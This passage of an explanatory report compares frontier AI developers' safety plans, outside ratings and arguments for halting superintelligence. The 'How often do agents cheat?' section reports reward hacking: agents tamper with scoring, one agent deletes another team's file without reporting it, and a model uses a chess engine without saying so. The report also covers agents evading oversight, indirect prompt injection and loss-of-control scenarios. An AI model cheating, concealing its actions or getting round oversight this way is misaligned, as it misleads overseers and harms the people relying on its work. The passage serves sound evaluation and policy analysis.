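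The team still relies heavily on the chain of thought. Many researchers had dismissed it because a model's written reasoning often doesn't match how it reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar reply that this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text. On a hard task, they argue, the model has to write down intermediate steps to succeed, so the text must contain the important information. This argument is persuasive for current designs, but a new design could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team has developed a way to measure how much unwritten step-by-step reasoning a design allows, and a plan for relying on other controls if the written reasoning stops being useful.

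DeepMind's researchers have also become more willing to criticize rivals. Shah and Anca Dragan argued for readable reasoning in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026 to publish work on AGI. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) that they described a worrying decline in the transparency of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. They argued that competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable and that regulation could help. They think companies can build more capable models if they design transparency in from the start, so they did not ask developers to stop.

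The institute has also begun to discuss what the 2025 paper set aside. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical approaches, better coordination among AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. He considers this a subject for empirical research and governance, no longer only for philosophers. However, in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Constantin (2026) quotes the institute's warning that nobody should read its essays "as Google's official view".

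### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's official rules are in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. For each capability level, Google recommends how securely the whole industry should protect the model's weights, using a security scale based on RAND's. Security level 2+ includes measures against dishonest employees and well-funded criminal groups, and levels 3 and 4 are stricter.

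| Danger | Critical level, simplified | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional severe harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional severe harm | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm | 2+ |
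| Faster AI research | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| Automated AI research | Can fully replace any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

Google doesn't quantify its level for faster research, whereas Anthropic sets its equivalent at a doubling in the rate of progress. Google's level for automation has a stricter cost condition than Anthropic's. An AI that could do the researchers' work at three times their cost would meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google's.

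Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels. One applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as reading the model's chain of thought.

It is less clear what happens when a condition fails. Google will not release a model past a critical level until an internal body accepts the remaining risk. For automated research, the same rule covers high-risk uses inside the company. It does not cover further development, so Google can keep training the model. Google requires security measures at that stage, but it may decide that weaker ones are enough if they match what other companies use for similar models. Its own standard could therefore fall if other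 companies' security is weak.

The framework's governance section is a single paragraph and does not name the people or bodies that make the decisions. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but this section thin. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also found it unclear who could stop a release without Google executives' agreement. It lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

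### What DeepMind's leaders want

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder and now its chair, fills some of the gaps. Hassabis writes that developers are in an extremely intense race and that capabilities are advancing faster than people's understanding of them. He favors "cautious optimism" and a US-led standards body that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. He hopes AGI will cure diseases and make resources plentiful, but thinks society as a whole should decide what values to live by afterwards.

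That describes the outcome DeepMind hopes for, but not how to get there from an unfinished research agenda. There may not be much time to work that out, since 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI as early as 2028 or 2029. Shane Legg, another co-founder, puts the chance of a minimal form of AGI by 2028 at 50%. In September he said that capabilities must not outrun safety and called Amodei's proposal to slow releases "worth considering", but neither statement commits Google to anything.

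### Safe Superintelligence: avoid the market

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with two colleagues. They planned to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing before it was ready. The plan was supposed to protect the company from the commercial pressure that Coxon later described at OpenAI and Anthropic. The founders promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while always keeping safety ahead.

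Sutskever softened the plan in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that going straight to superintelligence was still the default, but that he could imagine releasing something earlier if the work took longer than expected. He had also come to see more value in letting people experience powerful AI gradually, which is close to OpenAI's case for releasing models in steps.

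The main gap is that outsiders cannot tell whether safety is ahead of capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with published safety policies, and the company is not among them. Staying out of the market removes the pressure to ship products, but the company still faces pressure to reach superintelligence first, and it cannot learn from customers' use.

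### Microsoft: superintelligence with limits

Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that the team aims for a "humanist superintelligence" that serves people. Suleyman has contrasted this with AI that has unlimited autonomy, and he prefers systems with clear limits that solve particular problems, for example in medicine or clean energy. He argues that people can get most of the benefits without creating something that acts entirely on its own.

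Under its safety policy, Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. According to METR, the policy includes conditions for halting both release and development. That is a clearer answer than many companies give, but Microsoft has not explained how it would measure whether a superintelligence is humanist, or how it would keep its limits if customers preferred a rival's more autonomous system. AI that is very good at medical research may also need much of the general ability that Suleyman wants to contain.

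### Meta: a superintelligence for everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described "personal superintelligence" in a July 2025 letter. He wants everyone to have a highly capable assistant that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with a future in which a few central systems do all valuable work and people live on a share of the output. His plan is one of the few that start from the distribution of power.

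In the policy METR recorded in December 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the policy's critical level if the company could not reduce the danger. The policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company had also weakened its promise to pause.

Zuckerberg's plan has a more basic problem. If everyone has a powerful assistant, so do criminals. If Meta restricts what the assistants can do, Meta holds the power he wants to spread. Meta would also run the computers that many of these assistants depend on.

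### SpaceXAI and Mistral

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, wants to build an AI that seeks the truth about the universe. Musk has argued since 2023 that such an AI would want to keep humanity around because people are more interesting than empty planets. This is a weak safety argument, since it's possible to find something interesting without caring about it, as scientists can with laboratory mice. Musk's predictions would also leave very little time to test the idea. Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him predicting AGI in 2026 and AI smarter than all humans combined by 2030.

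The company's policy covers malicious use and loss of control, and relies on numerical test scores more than most developers' policies do. METR found conditions in it for halting a release but none for halting development. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure that linked a bad test result to a decision about release. The lack of a procedure matters more, because a threshold score is useless if the company does nothing when a model crosses it.

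The French company Mistral offers an alternative to a few large American suppliers, including models that customers can run and adapt themselves. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed talk of AGI as a kind of religion. A company that does not believe in AGI has little reason to plan for it, but its models could still help people do serious harm. Mistral was one of 16 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety policy. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute was still asking it to publish a full policy.

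### The Chinese developers

China's leading developers state their ambitions more clearly than their safety conditions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. He also said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-changing field, and he thought publishing models would do more to attract talented people. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and described a later stage in which AI improves itself and surpasses people. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also aim for AGI.

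The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, and METR's list has none from Moonshot either. Z.ai made the same promise in Seoul as Mistral. Moonshot's license for its 2025 model Kimi K2 contains a special condition, but it only requires very large businesses to display the model's name.

These companies do some safety work. Z.ai has procedures for responding to incidents and reducing threats from internal use. Alibaba has one safety team for its Qwen models and another for the wider company. It also discloses more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Otherwise, all three largely follow government rules, an approach the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called "complete passivity" toward extreme risks.

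That judgment is a little unfair, since a company that obeys a strict regulator may need fewer voluntary promises than one without. Binding rules can also be more reliable than a policy a company rewrites when it becomes inconvenient. But relying on regulation works only if the rules cover the danger. A company that aims for self-improving AI should be able to explain what would make it stop, whatever its government requires.

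### Should developers release the weights?

Most of the Chinese companies and Mistral publish the weights of important models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Meta did the same for years, though Zuckerberg wrote in his 2025 letter that it would have to be careful about what it released.

Supporters argue first that open weights spread power. A government or company can cut people off from a model that runs on the company's computers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of release, citing national security. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating without any established procedure. Officials could not have suspended a model that people had already downloaded.

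The second argument for releasing weights is that outsiders can scrutinize the model. Researchers who have the weights can study its inner workings and test whether its safeguards hold, while those who can only send it questions have to judge it by its answers. Google releases a family of smaller open models called Gemma, and its safety team has published tools that help outsiders examine them.

The main objection to releasing weights is that nobody can recall them. If someone discovers a year later that a model can help make a biological weapon, a company that kept the weights private can block requests for that help or withdraw the model, but a company that released them can do neither. Google warns in its framework that people who have the weights may be able to remove any safeguards trained into them. The developer also can no longer monitor use, and monitoring makes up much of DeepMind's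 second line of defense. Other people can improve the model after its release, so it may become more dangerous than when the developer tested it.

The Fable 5 case supports both sides, because the power to withdraw a model protects the public from dangerous models but also gives officials control over useful ones. For models that cannot cause severe harm, the benefits of openness seem larger. For a model near a critical level, publishing the weights by mistake could not be undone, whereas a developer who waits can still publish them later. Waiting also gives defenders time to fix weaknesses the model could exploit. But private weights are not completely safe either, since a thief can spread them just as widely.

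Google allows open release when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It also considers what other public models can already do, because releasing another similar model adds little danger. This is reasonable for a single decision. But once one developer has released a dangerous model, every other developer can use the same argument to release similar ones, so the least careful company could set the standard for all of them.

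### The plans side by side

A dash means that the developer has published no clear answer. Where a company has no official position, the table uses its leaders' statements.

| Developer | Who builds AGI? | How fast? | Safety conditions | If a condition fails | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Careful companies, under binding rules | Slower than now, preferably together | Four thresholds and regular risk reports | Leaders decide; must delay only with a clear lead | Large benefits, with democracies ahead |
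| OpenAI | Several companies, under shared limits | In steps, slowing when evidence is weak | High and Critical levels | Holds back release or training until it judges its safeguards sufficient | Superintelligence that people can still control; no figure for the limit |
| Google DeepMind | Leading companies, with a US-led standards body | Cautiously; open to a coordinated slowdown | Critical and tracked levels | Holds back release; training can continue | Abundance, with society choosing its values |
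| Safe Superintelligence | A company shielded from the market | As fast as possible with safety ahead | — | — | Safe superintelligence |
| Microsoft | — | — | Four risk levels in three areas | Halts release or development | Superintelligence with limits, serving people |
| Meta | — | — | Risk levels for weapons and cyberattacks, plus loss-of-control provisions | Promise to stop development, since weakened | A personal superintelligence for everyone |
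| SpaceXAI | — | — | Test scores for misuse and loss of control | Halts release; no rule for development | AI that seeks to understand the universe |
| Mistral | Rejects AGI as a goal | — | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek | Many developers, through open models | — | Government rules | — | AGI |
| Alibaba | — | — | Government rules | — | Self-improving superintelligence |
| Z.ai | — | — | Government rules | — | AGI |
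| Moonshot | — | — | — | — | AGI |

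## How outside assessors compare the developers

Developers write their own plans, so anyone who compares only the plans has to rely heavily on the companies' own claims. Among outside assessors, the Future of Life Institute grades companies' overall safety practices, METR compares the text of their safety policies, and the security startup Gray Swan tests how their models behave. Because these assessments cover different things, a company can do well on one and badly on another.

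### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute chose them based on their models' places on a public leaderboard, their continued investment in frontier AI, and geographic spread across North America, Europe and Asia. The index does not cover Microsoft, Moonshot or Safe Superintelligence.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains:

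- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): how well the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too.
- **Current harms** (9): the models' scores on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4): the quality of the company's published safety policy.
- **Existential safety** (4): the company's strategy for AI that matches or exceeds people, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers.
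- **Governance and accountability** (4): the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10): what the company publishes, which voluntary commitments it has joined, and how it behaves toward proposed safety laws.

Most of the evidence is public. The institute also sent out a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

Seven outside reviewers graded the developers. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, the machine learning researchers Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger, and Robert Trager, who studies international governance at Oxford. Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute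 averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, counting an A as 4.0, a B as 3.0 and so on.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
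| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

In its text, the institute gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. OpenAI also had a C+ in the previous edition, from winter 2025. Since then, xAI and DeepSeek have dropped from a D to an F, and Z.ai has dropped from a D to a D-. Meta has risen from a D to a D+ and from sixth place to fourth. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept their grades, and Mistral is new to the assessment.

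Even the leading companies have large gaps in how they assess risk. None of the nine companies ran a controlled experiment to test whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

#### Existential safety

In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI now have a D+, Google DeepMind has a D, and the other six companies fail. The improvement is tiny, and it may be due as much to a change in reviewers as to changes at the companies, since the panel gained a new member between editions.

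Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". The panel also found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the top three companies. That finding is too harsh on Google DeepMind, whose 2025 technical plan is a strategy, although it leaves superintelligence for later.

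Some reviewers also doubted the main technical methods. One objected to relying on interpretability because detecting a problem does not prevent it. Another pointed out that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably came from models that were too agreeable or obedient to their users. Better alignment with what users want would not help in those cases.

#### The turn to military work

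Military use is one of two new indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military applications of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they reversed course and began to seek defense partnerships, as xAI and Mistral were already doing. US officials accuse DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting the Chinese military, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny.

Reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. When journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

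It seems lopsided to single out Anthropic, which had lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. The reversals are more worrying for judging development plans, because four companies dropped a clear public rule within about two years and most of their promises about AGI are just as voluntary.

### What the safety policies have in common

METR proposed the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. In December 2025 it compared the twelve that companies had published by then and looked for nine elements:

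| Element | Policies that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 | — |
| Oversight of how the company applies the policy | 12 | — |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | — |
| Protection of the weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
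| A schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Six companies have policies that contain all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The policies most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A few also cover AI that copies itself, manipulates people or deceives its developers. The Canadian company Cohere deals with more ordinary problems, such as discriminatory results and insecure code.

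Policies that share an element can still set very different standards. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools people had in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Meta asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If several rival models already gave the same dangerous help, a new model could cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Meta's.

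METR's table also does not separate firm promises from weak ones. Four of the eight policies with conditions for halting development belong to companies that have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR examined.

Some of the agreement now comes from the law. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, explain the thresholds they use and follow their own rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for measurable risk levels. These rules should make the policies look more alike over time, whether or not the companies take them equally seriously.

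The nonprofit SaferAI rates companies on the quality of their published frameworks and last updated its rankings in July 2026. It looks at how a company identifies risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute had its own reviewers grade the frameworks, but it used the same indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than if they were fully independent.

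The institute's reviewers found two faults in almost all the policies. The policies rarely define their thresholds with numbers, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also let developers relax their rules when competitors don't apply similar ones, as Google's does for security.

### How often do agents cheat?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online on December 1, 2026, assesses models' behavior rather than developers' policies. Of its 17 benchmarks, the one that has drawn the most attention measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task.

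*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which Gray Swan gives each model 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

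Gray Swan has tested 20 models. Some of the results are:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
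| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, the exact order is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could be nearly as honest as the best models or about as bad as Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

The cheating rates also depend on how the tester words the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told the earlier GPT-6 Astra that the test would measure its ability to play chess. In all 20 attempts, the model used a chess engine, a program that plays far better than people, and didn't mention it in its final answers. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. In five more attempts, it never used the engine, and it lost. So a model may "cheat" partly because the instructions are unclear, but its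 failure to mention the engine is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

A model with a low score may still cheat more on harder work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a separate set of tests for agents that use tools, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Training probably suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. That would fit the Hugging Face incident, where many of the tasks were impossible. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five of the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests also tried to get around the rules.

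Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the first four places. There is no evidence that these ties affected the results, which Gray Swan publishes in full. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes the results hard for outsiders to repeat.

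### Google's place depends on the measure

METR found all nine elements in Google DeepMind's policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company's framework a C, partly because they could not tell who makes the decisions and found no way for outsiders to audit them. METR recorded which topics the policies address, and Google's addresses oversight, while the reviewers asked whether that oversight would work.

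On Gray Swan's cheating test, Google has the worst of the 20 models, and even its best-scoring model does worse than the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google comes first on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. East Money's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

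These results do not contradict each other. Resisting a stranger's hidden instructions is a different skill from completing a task honestly. Google's framework also covers severe dangers, such as weapons and automated research, and has little bearing on whether an agent deletes a colleague's file. A business choosing an agent should look at the particular model's scores, since the cheating scores of Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Those scores don't show whether Google would stop a dangerous training run. The reviewers' complaint about unclear authority is much more useful for judging that.

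### Disclosure can raise a grade without reducing risk

Information sharing makes up a sixth of a company's overall grade in the AI Safety Index, and the top three companies all got their best marks in that domain. A company that raised its information sharing grade from a D to a B would gain a third of a point overall, even if its models became no safer.

xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points, about what it would gain from moving up one step in one domain, for example from a D to a D+. It did not answer the institute's survey this time, and answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. It might therefore have avoided its overall F by filling in a questionnaire.

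Disclosure helps outsiders find problems. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing relates to its own use of a model, and it told the institute that the outside tests finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before such use. Reviewers could criticize the timing because OpenAI had disclosed it, while companies that disclosed nothing avoided that criticism.

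The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, largely because it runs the widest range of tests and works with many outside testers. A few weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, one of OpenAI's tests led to the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers had rewarded OpenAI for testing widely, which doesn't show that it tests safely. The grades also predate OpenAI's later pause, its dismissal of three safety researchers, and Anthropic's training delay.

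The institute acknowledges that it relies on what companies choose to publish. It can't verify their claims, and it has trouble telling a secretive company from a careless one. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. DeepSeek and Mistral may therefore be somewhat safer than their grades suggest, although it is reasonable to expect some evidence from a company that wants the public to trust it with AGI.

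### Who does the judging

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI. It organized the 2023 pause letter and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement, so a developer can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about a ban.

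This is only one of 37 indicators, and the institute's staff don't assign the grades. But they choose the questions, the evidence and the reviewers. Several reviewers have also taken strong public positions. Krueger, for instance, initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. People who study this subject usually have opinions about it, so a panel without opinions would be hard to find and might lack expertise. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, and publishing them would help readers see how much the reviewers disagreed.

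Other assessors face similar complaints. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes doubts about the independence of evaluators and the science behind their tests. Some evaluators also depend on developers for money. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers. An assessment is more convincing when groups with different sponsors and opinions reach it independently.

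### The best plan may still not be good enough

Anthropic has the highest grade in the index, a C+, but that doesn't make its plan adequate. The reviewers graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, so a top grade of C+ is cause for concern. The overall grade is also an average, which can hide a failure in the most important domain. A company with a B in five domains and an F in existential safety would score 2.5, which is also a C+. For anyone who believes that losing control of AI could kill everyone, a good whistleblower policy should not make up for that F.

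The grades don't correspond to any level of risk either, so nobody can convert a D+ for existential safety into a chance of disaster and compare it with Aaronson's limit of 2%. Gray Swan's percentages, though they look more precise, measure cheating on particular tasks, most of which could do little damage. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a developer running 50,000 agents would have about 400 that cheated. That might be a nuisance in office work, but about 700 agents were enough to attack Hugging Face.

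## The case for halting or banning superintelligence

If even the best-rated developer is unprepared for superintelligence, one answer is that nobody should build it yet. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody has a method for controlling a superintelligence.
2. If control fails, people may not get a second try.
3. The developers themselves admit both points.
4. Nobody may impose such a danger on everyone else without their agreement.

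If all four are true, developers should stop until people know how to control superintelligence and agree to build it.

### Why control could fail, perhaps only once

The best-known defense of the first two premises is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They argue that developers grow AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what the system's goals are. Good scores don't show what the system would do with more power and different options. They compare this to human evolution. People evolved to like sweet food because it contained energy, and then used their intelligence to invent sweeteners that contain almost none.

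A superintelligence could kill people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and raw materials. People could also get in the way, for instance by building a rival system.

Engineers usually learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that the first failure to control a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to launching a space probe. Engineers test probes for years and still lose some, because nobody can reach a probe after launch to repair it.

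OpenAI and Google DeepMind hope to avoid this problem by moving in small steps, so that they can learn about each model from the one before it. Small steps help, but at some point they still lead from systems people can switch off to systems they can't, and nobody knows where that point is. On the other hand, the first serious failure might be limited. Hugging Face survived the attack on it, and developers learned a lot. The second premise is much weaker if more warnings of that size come first and developers act on them.

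*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) adds that many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment. AI that is faster and cheaper than people would take over a growing share of the economy, and a handful of companies would run it. Governments that feared a rival's AI might go to war over it. Aguirre argues that people could lose control without any rebellion, because "we will grant power to it, or it will take it".

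Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind disputes the first premise, that AI will have catastrophically wrong goals by default, because he sees no compelling argument for it. But the case for a halt requires much less certainty than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests. Most people would refuse to accept a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks the chance is higher than that.

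### What developers admit

The third premise rests partly on the warnings from Hubinger and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that alignment remains unsolved. Aguirre also points out that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

These admissions are important, but critics sometimes overstate them. Developers admit that the methods don't exist yet, but many expect to find them in time. Dario Amodei thinks good choices can make the risk very small. The third premise therefore supports waiting but gives little support to a permanent ban.

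Some developers also accept that slower development would be safer. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. A month later, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. They disagree with supporters of a halt partly about whether anyone can get the other companies and countries to stop.

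The fourth premise is the moral one, and Olle Häggström's taxi ride shows its appeal. The premise would apply even to a developer who was right that the risk is small.

### Kinds of stop

People who want to stop AI development often want different things. In September 2023 a group of forecasters, activists and researchers debated a pause, and the blogger Scott Alexander sorted their positions in *Pause For Thought*.

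A *simple pause* lasts for a fixed time, such as the six months that the Future of Life Institute requested that March. The debate's organizers could not find anyone to defend it. Companies probably needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs, so a pause might have changed nothing. It would also have held back the careful companies most, because they were the most likely to comply.

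A *surgical pause* starts just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most useful models to study, and lasts almost as long as the leader's lead. Alexander writes that if the West were two years ahead of China, the ideal pause would last 1.9999 years. One company could do this alone, but it would have to know when danger is close and how far behind its rivals are. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead works the same way and has the same weakness, since it depends on both judgments.

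A *regulatory pause* lasts until a government agency is ready to license advanced models. David Manheim, who took part in the debate, proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve small systems quickly and examine frontier models closely. Alexander expects such an agency to be far too cautious, which he finds reassuring if AI might destroy the world. He cites American nuclear power, which he says has had no major accident since 1975 because the regulator stopped anyone from building plants. He overstates this, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and plants approved earlier kept opening. Still, regulators probably block good projects more often than they let through disastrous ones.

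Licensing won't help if an AI can trick the inspectors or is dangerous even during the tests. People who expect either problem usually want a total stop to development.

### MIRI's off switch

MIRI's technical governance team worked out a version of the total stop in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The team compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and rates each for four dangers:

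| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad values or rulers locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project: the US government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch: companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
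| Threat of sabotage: countries hold back for fear that rivals will attack their AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team considers the light-touch scenario, which is close to the present one, unstable as well as dangerous. It expects governments to step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. The team doubts that defensive technology will protect the public in the meantime, as some people hope, because biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against.

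Sabotage could slow AI down without a treaty, but only in the unusual case where security at AI companies is strong enough to keep terrorists out yet weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere.

The off switch would be a combination of technology, laws and institutions that lets countries jointly stop AI development when they decide to. Governments would need to know where advanced chips are, check what people use them for, and enforce limits. They would also need controls that don't depend on chips and a plan for emergencies. Many details are still open, and the team lists about 400 research questions across all the scenarios.

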